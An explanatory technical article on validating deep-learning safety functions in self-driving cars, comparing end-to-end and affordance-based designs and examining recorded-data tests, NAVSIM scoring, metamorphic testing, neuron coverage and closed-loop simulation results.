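# Validating deep-learning safety functions in self-driving cars: end-to-end networks and affordance-based perception

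## How learned driving systems work and what validating them means

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which software steers, accelerates and brakes for part or all of a journey. The software uses camera images, often with radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). Much of this software now consists of neural networks, which are layered mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training program adjusts the weights until the network reproduces a large collection of examples. Engineers increasingly use these networks for safety functions. A safety function is one whose failure can cause harm, such as lane keeping, or whose purpose is to prevent harm, such as emergency braking.

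Software for a safety function traditionally starts from a written specification. For example, a conventional braking routine might be required to brake fully whenever the car would reach an obstacle within some fixed number of seconds. A tester can find the code that implements this requirement and test it with values on either side of the limit. ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, builds on this practice. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, point out that the standard assumes a complete specification, so that engineers can check each step from requirement to design to code against the previous one.

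A network that recognises pedestrians breaks the assumption that a function can be completely specified, because even "pedestrian" is hard to define. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts with the dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", which leaves out someone in a wheelchair. It then considers "person", to capture what the engineers meant, but that includes the driver of the next car. Salay and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the concept itself rather than careless drafting, since rules capture such human categories only in part and examples have to supply the rest. If so, a learned component may be the only workable way to build the function, and the demand for a complete specification has to be relaxed. Partial specifications are still possible. Their example is a rule that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, which would filter out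 some false detections but would not reduce missed ones.

The training set then serves as the specification, but a poor one, because it covers only some of the situations the car will meet. Dangerous situations tend to be rare in it because they are rare on the road. Good results on the training examples are not a valid check on the network, since it was trained to fit those same examples. Retraining a network on slightly different data can also change its internal structure a great deal, even where its behaviour looks similar, so engineers cannot simply reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment.

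### Three ways to divide the driving task

In mediated perception, the traditional design, separate modules find the lane markings, vehicles, signs and pedestrians and combine them into a model of the surroundings. A planner uses this model to decide, for example, whether to brake or overtake when the car approaches a slower one on a motorway. Engineers train an end-to-end network as a whole to turn sensor input into a steering command or a planned path. Affordance-based perception falls between these two designs. A network estimates a few quantities that bear directly on what the car can safely do (affordances), such as the gap to the car ahead, and a separate controller computes the command from them. *DeepDriving* (Chen, Seff and colleagues, 2015) proposed this third design under the name "direct perception".

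They objected that mediated perception solves a harder problem than driving requires. Most of the objects in a scene do not affect the next decision, which is only a choice of direction and speed. Advocates of end-to-end networks object instead to the hand-built interfaces between modules. Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) argue in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* that these interfaces lose information that later stages need.

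An interface is useful to safety assessors because they can set requirements for it. For example, a tester can check a lane detector's output against a tape measure. Salay and colleagues observe that an end-to-end network has no units that engineers could develop and test separately. Even if analysts find parts in the trained network that seem to have distinct functions, those parts emerged during training and may change arbitrarily when the network is retrained. Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage end-to-end learning.

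### End-to-end control from ALVINN to PilotNet

Pomerleau's 1989 paper *ALVINN* (Autonomous Land Vehicle in a Neural Network) described a network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network received a camera image of 30 by 32 points, a laser range image of 8 by 32, and one value recording whether the road had just looked lighter or darker than its surroundings. These 1,217 inputs fed 29 hidden units, which fed 45 output units, each representing one curvature between sharp left and sharp right. The van steered along the curvature of the most active output unit.

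Pomerleau trained the network on 1,200 computer-generated road pictures, because a sufficient variety of real ones was hard to collect. On new artificial pictures, it came within two units of the correct curvature about 90% of the time. In the van, it followed a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second, in sunny autumn weather. A conventional image-processing program had driven the same course twice as fast, but it had taken many months to tune, while the network trained in half an hour. Pomerleau thought the main advantage was that "the data, not the programmer" picked out the relevant features of the image, but this is also the main difficulty for a safety assessor.

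He had already noticed two of the weaknesses that recurred in later work. At a fork, the network could favour both branches and swing between them. A network that learns from a human driver also needs examples of recovering from mistakes, which a competent driver rarely provides. A later version did learn from people, and according to *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, it needed less than five minutes of watching a human driver respond to a new situation.

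PilotNet, a system from the chip maker NVIDIA, is the modern reference point. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) collected about 72 hours of human driving, mostly in central New Jersey, by day and night and in fog, rain and snow, then selected the stretches where the driver was keeping to a lane. Their network had nine layers: one that normalised the image, five convolutional layers (which scan the image with small learned filters) and three fully connected layers, with about 250,000 weights in all. Its single output was the inverse of the turning radius, 1/r, which passes smoothly through zero when the car goes straight. Training minimised the mean squared difference between this output and the human driver's command. Because the recordings lacked examples of a car recovering after going off course, the team used two side cameras and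 image warping to imitate the view from a car that had drifted or turned, and paired each view with the steering that would bring the car back within two seconds.

To score the network, Bojarski and colleagues ran it in a simulator on about three hours of recorded routes. Whenever the simulated car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, the program counted an intervention and put the car back. They assumed that a real takeover would last six seconds. With n interventions in T seconds of driving,

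$$\text{autonomy} = \left(1 - \frac{6n}{T}\right)\cdot 100.$$

They also reported that the car steered itself about 98% of the time on a typical road drive from Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands. Setting the formula to 98 gives 6n/T = 0.02, so T/n = 6/0.02 = 300 seconds. A human therefore had to step in about once every five minutes, or every five kilometres at 60 km/h. An autonomy of 99.9% would still mean one intervention every 100 minutes.

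The 300-second interval is uncertain because it applies the simulator's formula to the road figure, which is a measured share of time that excludes lane changes and turns from one road to another. If real takeovers lasted twelve seconds on average, the same 98% would mean one takeover every ten minutes. The score also covers only steering, since the test car's adaptive cruise control handled the speed.

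The same paper reports a drive of ten miles (16 km) on the Garden State Parkway, a divided highway, without intervention. That run was probably fairly lucky, since Bojarski and colleagues wrote in 2020 that early versions of PilotNet averaged about 10 km between interventions on that road. By 2020 the average on highways had reached about 500 km.

### Affordances in DeepDriving

PilotNet learned to follow a lane, but traffic poses a further problem for direct imitation. Chen and colleagues give the example of approaching a slower car. One driver stays behind it, another passes on the left, and a third passes on the right, though the camera images are nearly identical. A network trained to minimise squared error does best on such data by outputting the average of the drivers' steering, and the average of left and right is straight ahead, into the slower car.

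*DeepDriving* therefore trained its network to predict 13 indicators instead, chosen for a highway of up to three lanes. The angle between the car and the road always applies. Seven others apply while the car is inside a lane, and five while it straddles a lane marking, as in a lane change. Both sets apply in an overlap zone, so that the switch between them is smooth. Chen and colleagues recorded 12 hours of human driving in TORCS, an open-source racing game whose engine supplies the true value of every indicator, which gave them 484,815 labelled images. The driver sometimes left the road or hit other cars on purpose so that the data would include such situations. The table gives the trained network's mean errors on 8,639 images from three tracks outside the training set, counting distances to other cars only when those cars were 2 to 50 metres ahead.

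| Active | Indicator | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Always | Angle between car and road | 0.033 rad |
| In a lane | Left marking of the left lane | 0.188 m |
| In a lane | Left marking of the current lane | 0.155 m |
| In a lane | Right marking of the current lane | 0.159 m |
| In a lane | Right marking of the right lane | 0.183 m |
| In a lane | Car ahead, left lane | 5.085 m |
| In a lane | Car ahead, current lane | 4.738 m |
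| In a lane | Car ahead, right lane | 7.983 m |
| On a marking | Marking to the left | 0.316 m |
| On a marking | Marking under the car | 0.308 m |
| On a marking | Marking to the right | 0.294 m |
| On a marking | Car ahead, left lane | 8.784 m |
| On a marking | Car ahead, right lane | 10.740 m |

An ordinary program does the rest. Its steering rule is

$$\text{steerCmd} = C\left(\text{angle} - \frac{\text{dist\_center}}{\text{road\_width}}\right),$$

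where dist_center is the car's distance from the centre line of its lane and C is a coefficient that depends on driving conditions. Take a car that points straight along a road 4 metres wide but sits 0.4 metres off centre. The bracket comes to −0.1, and the car turns towards the centre. Once its heading differs from the road's by 0.1 radians, a little under six degrees, the two terms cancel and the wheel straightens. As the remaining distance shrinks, the angle term takes over and turns the car parallel to the road again. To change lanes, the program simply switches to the centre line of the other lane.

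Because the rule is explicit, anyone can calculate how a perception error affects it. On the same road, an error of 0.16 metres in dist_center changes the bracketed term by 0.04, about as much as the mean error in the angle. The controller corrects its course ten times a second, so isolated errors of this size do little harm.

Speed is a more delicate matter. The program sets the desired speed behind another car by

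$$v = v_{max}\left(1 - e^{-\frac{c}{v_{max}}\,dist - d}\right),$$

with constants c and d to be calibrated, so that a larger estimated gap means a higher speed. An estimate 5 metres too long is dangerous and one 5 metres too short merely wastes time, yet a mean absolute error treats them alike. Chen and colleagues found the distance estimates reliable up to about 30 metres and noisier beyond. At the game's baseline speed of 72 km/h that is a second and a half of travel, which they judged sufficient for the game.

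Chen and colleagues report that their affordance system drove in TORCS without any collision. For comparison, they trained a direct-control network in the same game, and in traffic it steered erratically and frequently hit the car in front. This is limited evidence for the affordance design, because the comparison was made in a video game in 2015 and gives no collision rate for either system. The direct-control network also learned from just over 80,000 images of driving in traffic, about a sixth as many as the affordance network. That difference matters, because when they trained the affordance network on only 86,564 images, its mean error in estimating the distance to the car ahead in the same lane rose from 4.7 to 8.6 metres.

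The comparison with mediated perception was closer. Chen and colleagues trained a separate pair of networks on KITTI, a collection of recordings from European streets, and compared their distance estimates with those of a conventional car detector. Both were off by about 5.8 metres on average along the direction of travel. When false alarms were excluded, the average error was 4.3 metres for the networks and 5.0 for the detector.

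An affordance-based controller is limited by its list of indicators. Sun, Vianney and Cao (2019) note in *Affordance Learning In Direct Perception for Autonomous Driving* that people have to choose the affordances in advance, and that the 13 for TORCS suited a world without intersections, pedestrians or traffic lights. Conditional Affordance Learning, a later system for simulated city streets, used a different set of six. Sun and colleagues trained a network on real street photographs to estimate, among other things, the distance to the next intersection and the number of lanes. Each list acts as a small specification, which can be incomplete. If a hazard affects none of the chosen quantities, the controller cannot react to it, however accurate the network is.

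### How the two designs converged

Within a few years, PilotNet moved from steering angles towards more readable outputs. A steering angle does not determine a car's path, which also depends on the vehicle and the slope of the road, and it is hard to combine with a separate obstacle detector. By 2020, according to Bojarski and colleagues, the network produced seven trajectories for different manoeuvres, which an independent controller could follow. It also predicted the lane boundaries so that other developers could plan their own paths from them. A system that used only these boundaries would be affordance-based.

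Larger systems now routinely combine these designs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose components pass learned numerical codes to one another and whose training signal runs through the whole model. The model also outputs objects, their attributes and a road graph, partly so that software in the car can check its driving decisions. Understanding AI's commentary *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* interprets this as the same end-to-end training that Tesla uses. But Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns against a pure pixels-to-steering network, which it describes as a black box. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo vice president says that competitors' reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risk. Apart from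 the Understanding AI commentary, these are Waymo's own statements about its product and its competitors' products.

Recent papers use "end-to-end" in different ways. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) still uses it for one learned module that replaces all the others, while *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) includes "modular end-to-end" systems, which keep their intermediate stages and train them under a shared objective. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, August 2026), also a survey, uses the term most broadly and counts *DeepDriving* itself as end-to-end. That fits awkwardly with the survey's own definition, which requires the final training objective to be a driving action or plan, because Chen and colleagues trained their network to predict 13 numbers accurately, without any feedback from the resulting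 drive.

For validation, what a system is called matters less than how information reaches the part that plans or controls the driving. In *DeepDriving*, all the controller's information about the road and traffic passes through the 13 indicators, so a limit on their errors also limits what the controller can do wrong. In a system like Waymo's, the planner receives learned codes as well as readable objects, so an assessor may find every object in the right place and still not know why the planner chose its path.

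### Verification, validation and the terms of testing

Verification checks a system against its specification, and validation checks that it is safe and fit for its real use. *DeepDriving*'s controller shows how the two can come apart. The game car had no view behind it, so after overtaking it could not tell whether the lane beside it was free. Chen and colleagues assumed that their car was faster than all the others and let it change lanes once enough time had passed on a timer. A tester could verify that the program obeys the timer. Validation for a real motorway would fail, because there a faster car may be coming up in that lane. The car would then be dangerous with every part working as designed, a kind of risk that a second standard, ISO 21448, addresses. (Machine-learning engineers also speak of a "validation set", which is just data they hold back to tune a network. And the "validation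 layer" in Waymo's cars, which checks each planned path as the car drives, is in the terms used here a runtime monitor.)

Whether a driving system is fit for use depends on its operational design domain (ODD), the stated range of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its makers intend it to work. PilotNet's figure of 500 km between interventions applies to divided, limited-access highways, excluding the places where they split or merge, so applying it to city streets would be a mistake.

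A network can also fail inside its stated domain through distribution shift, a difference between the data it learned from and the data it meets in use. In late 2016 NVIDIA prepared PilotNet for a demonstration on a closed course in Las Vegas, using training data the team had recorded there in the rain. The car drove worse when the sun came out. When the organisers changed the fencing and banners around the track, it failed to stay in its lanes and the team had to retrain it on the spot, although the lanes were still there and a human driver would hardly have noticed the difference. An ODD describes conditions with words like "dry" and "daylight", but the network may depend on conditions that those words don't cover.

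Tests can also be open-loop or closed-loop. In an open-loop test, the system runs on recorded data, and its output does not change the input it receives next. If the recording shows a car cutting across three lanes of a motorway, the tester can compare the system's braking command with what the human driver did, but the command does not affect the rest of the recording. Guan and colleagues note that such comparisons take few resources and are easy to reproduce, but often don't show whether the system would have avoided a collision or recovered from its own mistakes. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions do change its later input. If it brakes for the car cutting in, the following images show a wider gap between the two cars.

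PilotNet's 2016 simulator only partly closed the loop. It warped each recorded frame to match where the network had steered the car, so a steering error changed the frames that followed. The other cars in the video kept to their recorded paths, whatever the network did.

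## Tests on recorded driving data

An open-loop test needs a reference answer for each output. For an affordance estimate, the reference is a measurement. If the network estimates that the car ahead is 31 metres away and a laser scanner measured 28, the error is 3 metres. Testers average such errors over thousands of images, as Chen and colleagues did for their 13 indicators. For an end-to-end network, the reference is usually what the human driver did. Testers compare steering angles or calculate the displacement error, which is the distance between the positions the network planned for the next few seconds and those the car reached.

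A distance has one true value, but a driver often has several safe choices. Displacement error, the distance between a planned path and the recorded one, therefore can't alone show whether a plan is safe. If the recorded driver passed a parked van with 60 centimetres to spare, a plan that leaves 1.2 metres and a plan that scrapes the van both have a displacement error of 60 centimetres.

Affordance scores avoid this ambiguity, but they measure the network's errors only on images taken from where the recording car drove. Once a controller acts on slightly wrong estimates, the car drifts to positions and angles that may be missing from the recordings. Guan and colleagues also point out that the usual perception scores may be only weakly related to how well a car plans.

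### Prediction error and driving success

If a low error on recordings predicted good driving, testers could skip much of the slow and costly simulation. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) checked this in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, using the open-source driving simulator CARLA. They trained 45 steering networks that differed in training data, depth and training method. Each network attempted 25 routes in a town and weather it had not been trained on, while an automated expert controlled the throttle and brake. The team compared the share of routes each network completed with its mean squared steering error on recordings from the same town.

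With recordings from a single forward camera, the usual set-up, the correlation between recorded error and driving success had a strength of only 0.39, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The error therefore accounted for about 15% of the variation in success (0.39 squared). Two of the networks had the same mean squared error in the new town, 0.0066, yet one completed 4% of its routes and the other 56%. Codevilla and colleagues used only the half of the networks with the lowest recorded error. Narrowing the range like this usually weakens a correlation, but developers have to choose among these better networks.

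The correlation improved most with better test data. It rose to 0.54 with recordings in which the team had disturbed the expert's steering, and to 0.77 with two extra cameras facing 30 degrees left and right. Such images test whether the network would steer back after going off course, the skill that PilotNet's side cameras were meant to teach. With the single camera, replacing the squared error with the absolute error gave 0.61, and scoring only whether the network chose left, right or straight gave 0.65.

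An average also does not show how errors are spread over time. Errors that alternate between left and right make the car weave slightly, while a small error that persists in one direction carries it out of its lane. One large error in a bend can cause a crash but barely change the average.

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, measured how often tests on recorded images and tests in which the network steers the car give different results. They tested three steering networks from a public competition held by the online school Udacity in 2016, using 90 scenarios generated in a commercial simulator. In each scenario they first scored the network on images from a correctly steered drive, then let it steer the car. A network passed the recorded test if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees, and the driven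 test if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre. These limits roughly match, because a car at 30 km/h covers 22.5 metres in 2.7 seconds, and a heading error of 2.5 degrees over that distance moves it 22.5 × tan 2.5° ≈ 1 metre sideways.

The recorded and driven tests disagreed in 46%, 63% and 60% of the scenarios for the three networks. Together, the networks passed 194 of 270 recorded tests, but in 150 of those cases the car strayed too far from the lane centre in the driven test. They failed the other 76 recorded tests, and failed the driven test too in all but two of those cases. A failed recorded test was therefore a reliable warning, but a pass meant little, since 23% of the drives after a pass were acceptable, compared with 17% of all drives. In one scenario the error stayed below one degree on every image, but the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of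 its lane.

Part of this gap arises because the recorded test averages over the whole drive, while the driven test counts the worst moment. Ul Haq and colleagues say that other reasonable thresholds would not change their conclusion. They also looked for conditions, such as road type or weather, in which the recorded test could replace the driven one. Their best rule for predicting when the two tests agree was right about 71% of the time, which is too low to justify skipping the simulation.

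Those three networks are now ten years old, and most current systems output a planned path instead of a steering angle, but the problem remains. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for seven later planners and found no significant correlation between displacement error and the driving score in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in simulation. UniAD had the lowest displacement error of the seven and the second-lowest driving score. The paper gives a rank correlation of −0.36, but the values in its table yield −0.14. With seven planners, however, only a very strong correlation would have been significant.

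Wang and colleagues also cite work from Waymo, which found that error on recorded data and closed-loop failures follow a regular curve within one family of networks, but not across different designs. If that is right, error on recorded data is more useful to a developer comparing versions of one network than to an assessor comparing rival systems.

### Planners that hardly use their cameras

A planner can achieve a low displacement error without using any images of the road. Many researchers have tested end-to-end planners on nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) built a small network for this dataset, Ego-MLP, that received no camera images. Its only inputs were the car's speed, acceleration and yaw angle, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. They compared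 it with UniAD and VAD, two well-known camera-based planners, and then tampered with VAD's inputs. The table gives averages over plans for one, two and three seconds ahead.

| Planner | Displacement error | Collisions | Paths crossing the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Ego-MLP (no cameras) | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD, camera images blanked | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
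| VAD, speed reading halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |

The network without cameras had a lower displacement error than both planners that used them, mainly because the car drives straight ahead in 73.9% of the nuScenes data, where predicting that it will continue as before is nearly always right. The turn command also helps, because on nuScenes it is usually derived from where the human driver ended up, so it reveals part of the path the network has to predict.

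The cameras did help somewhat. Blanking them raised VAD's collision rate from 0.33% to 0.54%, and UniAD's paths crossed the road edge about half as often as Ego-MLP's. Li and colleagues added the road-edge measure because the two usual measures did not count these crossings. It also revealed a flaw in UniAD's final step, which was meant to steer paths away from other vehicles. That step cut collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised road-edge crossings from 1.72% to 7.83%.

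### NAVSIM's four-second simulation

*NAVSIM* (2024), by a team from the University of Tübingen and several other institutions, presents a benchmark designed to meet these criticisms. The team started with 120 hours of recorded driving and removed the easy scenes, where holding speed and direction scored above 80%. They also removed scenes where the human driver's own path scored below 80%, partly to filter out faulty labels. The filtering lowered the average score for holding speed and direction from 79% to 22%. On the filtered test scenes, a network given only the car's own motion and the turn command scored 65.6%, while all the planners with cameras scored above 83%.

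The planner receives the recorded sensor data once and commits to a path for the next four seconds. A program then moves the car along that path in steps of a tenth of a second, while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score depends on what happens in this short simulation, so a safe path loses nothing merely for differing from the human driver's. Its formula is

$$\text{PDMS} = NC \cdot DAC \cdot \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}.$$

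NC (no collision) is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 1 otherwise. DAC (drivable-area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road and 1 otherwise. EP is the car's progress as a fraction of the most that a rule-based planner could safely achieve. TTC (time to collision) is 0 if the car would, at any point, soon hit another vehicle by keeping its speed and heading, and 1 otherwise. C is 1 for a comfortable ride.

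A safe, comfortable plan that makes 80% of the possible progress scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.92. A car that waits needlessly at a clear junction scores 7/12 = 0.58, and one that drives into a pedestrian scores 0. The two plans for passing the parked van had the same displacement error but get very different scores on this metric.

The planner still gets no feedback during the four seconds, and other drivers do not react to it. A car that brakes for no reason and gets hit from behind is not at fault under the scoring rules. For reasons like these, *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classifies NAVSIM as an open-loop test with simulation-based metrics, and the NAVSIM team recommends using closed-loop simulators alongside it.

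NAVSIM's second version adds a test of recovery from errors. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) render artificial camera images in advance from positions around the point the human driver reached after four seconds, up to two metres to either side. The planner plans again from each position. The final score is the score for its first plan multiplied by a weighted average of the scores for the new plans, with the most weight on those that start close to where the first plan ended. Other vehicles now react to the car according to a simple rule.

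Across 83 planners, this two-stage score had a correlation of 0.89 with closed-loop simulation results, compared with 0.83 for a single-stage score. However, these planners received the true positions of everything around them instead of camera images. The correlation therefore supports the scoring method, but it does not show that a camera-based planner would make the same mistakes on rendered images as on a road.

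For eight of the camera-based planners that Wang and colleagues compared, the original NAVSIM score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the Bench2Drive driving score. This was much stronger than the correlation for displacement error, although eight planners from published tables are a small sample. Progress was the best single predictor, with a correlation of 0.83, while the collision term's correlation was only 0.45. All eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, so that term does little to distinguish them.

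The planner SafeDrive came third of eight on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to overcautious driving, which Bench2Drive penalises. Their own figures do not fit this explanation well, because two planners that made less progress than SafeDrive on NAVSIM did better on Bench2Drive. The version of the driving score they used also counts slow driving separately.

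NAVSIM can also understate an improvement that matters when the car's earlier decisions affect the situations it faces later. *DriveMind* (October 2026) reports that a component for tracking beliefs about the scene raised the NAVSIM score only from 78.2 to 81.0 but produced much larger gains in Bench2Drive.

The highest-scoring systems have little room left to improve. *CLOVER* (2026) reports 94.5 on the first version, where the human driver's path scores 94.8. On the second version, the same system scores 90.4 or 87.2, depending on the release of the evaluation code, so published scores are comparable only if they come from the same release.

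### Scenes with a score of zero

A planner can score close to the human driver and still collide in many scenes. The NAVSIM team removed every scene in which the human scored below 80 out of 100, so the human path never collides or leaves the road in the remaining scenes. It loses points almost entirely on progress. A planner with a perfect score in 95% of the scenes and a collision in the other 5% would average 95, slightly more than the human.

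In *DriveSafer*, Sural and Rajkumar (2026) counted the scenes with a score of zero. DiffusionDrive, the planner they started from, averaged 88.1 and scored zero in 653 of 12,146 scenes, or about one in 19. They retrained it with extra penalties for leaving the road, coming too close to others and moving abruptly. Their system also generates variants of each planned path, for example with a 5% change in speed or a small shift sideways. It predicts where other road users will be and picks the variant that looks safest.

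The number of scenes scoring zero fell by 48% to 340, while the average score rose by only 2.2 points to 90.3. Excluding the zeros, the average was 93.1 before the change and 92.9 after it. Practically all of the improvement therefore came from fewer failures, which the overall average alone does not show.

The 48% improvement comes mostly from keeping the car on the road. Scenes in which the car left the drivable area fell from 448 to 154, but the collision term rose only from 98.2 to 98.3. DriveSafer checks its candidate paths against a map, and the benchmark also uses a map to decide whether a path leaves the road, so part of the gain may come from optimising for the test. Even after the change, the planner failed in about one in 36 four-second scenes. This rate does not apply to ordinary driving, because the NAVSIM team selected the scenes for difficulty.

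### Altered images and neuron coverage

A recording contains only the weather and light of the day it was made. Testers can add variety by darkening or blurring the images or by drawing in rain and fog, but nobody has driven in the altered scene, so there is no reference answer. They can instead check a metamorphic relation, which is a rule for how the outputs for two related inputs should compare. Testers can apply it without knowing the correct output for either input. For example, mirroring an image should reverse the steering angle.

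Tian, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *DeepTest*, used the relation that rain, fog or blur should leave the steering nearly unchanged. Because even the original predictions were imperfect, they allowed some tolerance:

$$(\hat\theta_i - \theta_{t,i})^2 \le \lambda \cdot \text{MSE}_{orig},$$

where $\hat\theta_i$ is the human driver's angle for image i, $\theta_{t,i}$ is the network's angle for the altered image, and MSE_orig is the network's mean squared error on the unaltered images. The tester chooses λ. Chauffeur, one of the Udacity networks, had a root mean square error of about 2.3 degrees in Ul Haq and colleagues' measurements. With λ = 4, its angle on an altered image may differ from the human's by up to √4 × 2.3 = 4.6 degrees. If the driver steered 3 degrees to the right and Chauffeur steers 2 degrees to the left once fog is added, the difference is 5 degrees and the test fails.

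Tian and colleagues reported thousands of erroneous behaviours in three Udacity networks. These occurred on recorded images, and the networks never drove a car in the test, so the count does not show how many crashes would have followed. A real car gets a new image a fraction of a second later and may correct itself.

A planner can also pass such a test simply because it makes little use of its cameras. Li and colleagues added simulated snow, fog, glare and rain to VAD's camera images, and its displacement error rose only from 0.37 to about 0.45 metres. With the blanked images, the error was still only 0.46 metres. VAD's plans hardly changed in bad weather because they depended so little on the cameras. A tester therefore also needs relations that require the output to change, for example when the road ahead disappears from view.

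In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) also avoided the need for a reference answer, by running several networks on the same image and searching for small changes, such as different lighting or a dark patch, that made the networks disagree. The search also tried to activate neurons that earlier tests had left inactive. They measured this with neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test image.

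Neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a test set activates, is modelled on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests has run. Code coverage can't measure how thoroughly a network has been tested, because a single image runs practically every line. Neuron coverage is a poor substitute, because each neuron can contribute to many behaviours, so a test set might activate every neuron without including a child running into the road. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the measure in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They generated test sets designed to raise coverage and found that higher coverage went with fewer detected defects and images that were less natural. High neuron coverage is therefore not evidence that a network has been tested enough.

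Testers can count driving situations instead. Ul Haq and colleagues described each scenario by 32 attributes, such as road type, weather and headlights, and chose their 90 scenarios so that every pair of attribute values occurred at least once. The set leaves out most combinations of three or more values, but an assessor can compare the list with the car's operational design domain to see what is missing.

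## Tests in closed-loop simulation

In a closed-loop simulation, the simulator renders the images that the car's cameras would record from its current position, and the driving system computes a steering, throttle or brake command from them. The simulator then calculates how the command moves the car, moves the other road users, and renders the next images from the new positions, repeating this cycle many times a second.

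In this loop, small errors can add up. Let $x_t$ be the car's distance from the lane centre at step t. Suppose that at every step the network's steering removes a fraction k of this distance but also adds a fresh error e in one direction:

$$x_{t+1} = (1-k)\,x_t + e.$$

With k = 0.1 and e = 2 centimetres, the distance levels off at e/k = 20 centimetres and the car stays in its lane. A network that has rarely seen images from off-centre positions may not correct for them at all (k = 0). The distance then grows by 2 centimetres a step, and at ten steps a second the car is a metre off centre after five seconds. If the unfamiliar images make the network steer slightly further away (k = −0.1), the car is a metre off centre in less than two seconds. On recordings of a car in the lane centre, all three networks would show the same error of 2 centimetres.

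Engineers call this compounding error. Guan and colleagues trace it to the training data, which contains the situations an expert driver gets into, while the network's own mistakes lead it into different ones. PilotNet's side cameras were one remedy, and affordance networks need something similar.

### Conditional Affordance Learning in CARLA

*Conditional Affordance Learning for Driving in Urban Environments* (Sauer, Savinov and Geiger, 2018) compares an affordance-based system with an end-to-end network on the same streets in CARLA. This simulator models towns with traffic lights, cars, pedestrians and weather, and supplies the true position of every object. The affordance-based system, CAL, estimates six affordances from a single front camera.

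| Affordance | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Hazard stop (an obstacle just ahead) | true or false |
| Red traffic light | true or false |
| Speed sign | none, 30, 60 or 90 km/h |
| Distance to the car ahead | 0 to 50 m |
| Angle between car and road (ψ) | −π to π |
| Distance to the centre line (d) | −2 to 2 m |

The last two depend on a route command to turn left, turn right or go straight, since at a junction the relevant centre line is that of the lane the car should take. An ordinary controller steers by the angle

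$$\delta = \psi + \arctan\left(\frac{k\,d}{v}\right),$$

where v is the speed and k a constant (unrelated to the k above), so that the car corrects more gently at higher speed. A damping term reduces swaying. The controller brakes fully once the network puts the probability of a hazard above 0.7.

Because the affordances have exact definitions, an assessor can check them before any test. The hazard zone extends 8.2 metres ahead of the front axle. A car braking at 8 m/s², roughly the limit on dry tarmac, needs v²/16 metres to stop (v in m/s), which is 1.9 metres from 20 km/h and 12 metres from 50 km/h. Above about 41 km/h, the car could not stop in time for a pedestrian standing in the road, even with a perfect hazard estimate. The distance affordance reaches 50 metres but covers only vehicles. The comparison did not reveal this weakness because Sauer and colleagues limited the car to 20 km/h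 to match the other systems.

The network was trained on about 240,000 images from one CARLA town, using three cameras half a metre apart and random rotations of up to 15 degrees to counter compounding error. A tenth of the training drives included deliberately provoked rear-end collisions, so that the data would contain such hazards. The tests covered that town and a second one, with 25 drives for each combination of task, town and weather. The table gives the share of drives that reached the goal in time on the hardest task, crossing town among other cars and pedestrians.

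| Test conditions | CAL | End-to-end imitation | Modular pipeline | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town, familiar weather | 83% | 83% | 77% | 7% |
| Training town, new weather | 82% | 82% | 89% | 2% |
| New town, familiar weather | 64% | 38% | 24% | 2% |
| New town, new weather | 64% | 42% | 44% | 4% |

In the training town, CAL and the end-to-end imitation network performed similarly. In the new town, CAL did clearly better, and in familiar weather it drove 26.5 kilometres per collision with a pedestrian, compared with 1.9 for the imitation network. But it hit a static object every 360 metres, slightly more often than the imitation network. Sauer and colleagues explain that the car sometimes slid along a railing, which the simulator counted as repeated collisions.

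The comparison does not isolate the effect of the affordances, because CAL also used short sequences of images, which alone cut its error in the road angle by 74% compared with single images. The readable outputs did help to explain why CAL did worse than the imitation network on one straight-road task. The team found that tree shadows in one type of weather had distorted the estimate of d, so the car sometimes drifted off the street.

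A drive could count as a success in this test even if the car had hit something on the way, as Agarwal, Arora and Schneider (2021) point out in *Affordance-based Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving*. They compared later systems on NoCrash, a CARLA test in which a collision makes the drive a failure. The table shows the success rates they give for the new town in familiar weather.

| System | Empty streets | Regular traffic | Dense traffic |
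|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional imitation learning | 48% | 27% | 10% |
| CAL | 36% | 26% | 9% |
| CILRS | 51% | 44% | 38% |
| Implicit Affordances | 99% | 87% | 42% |
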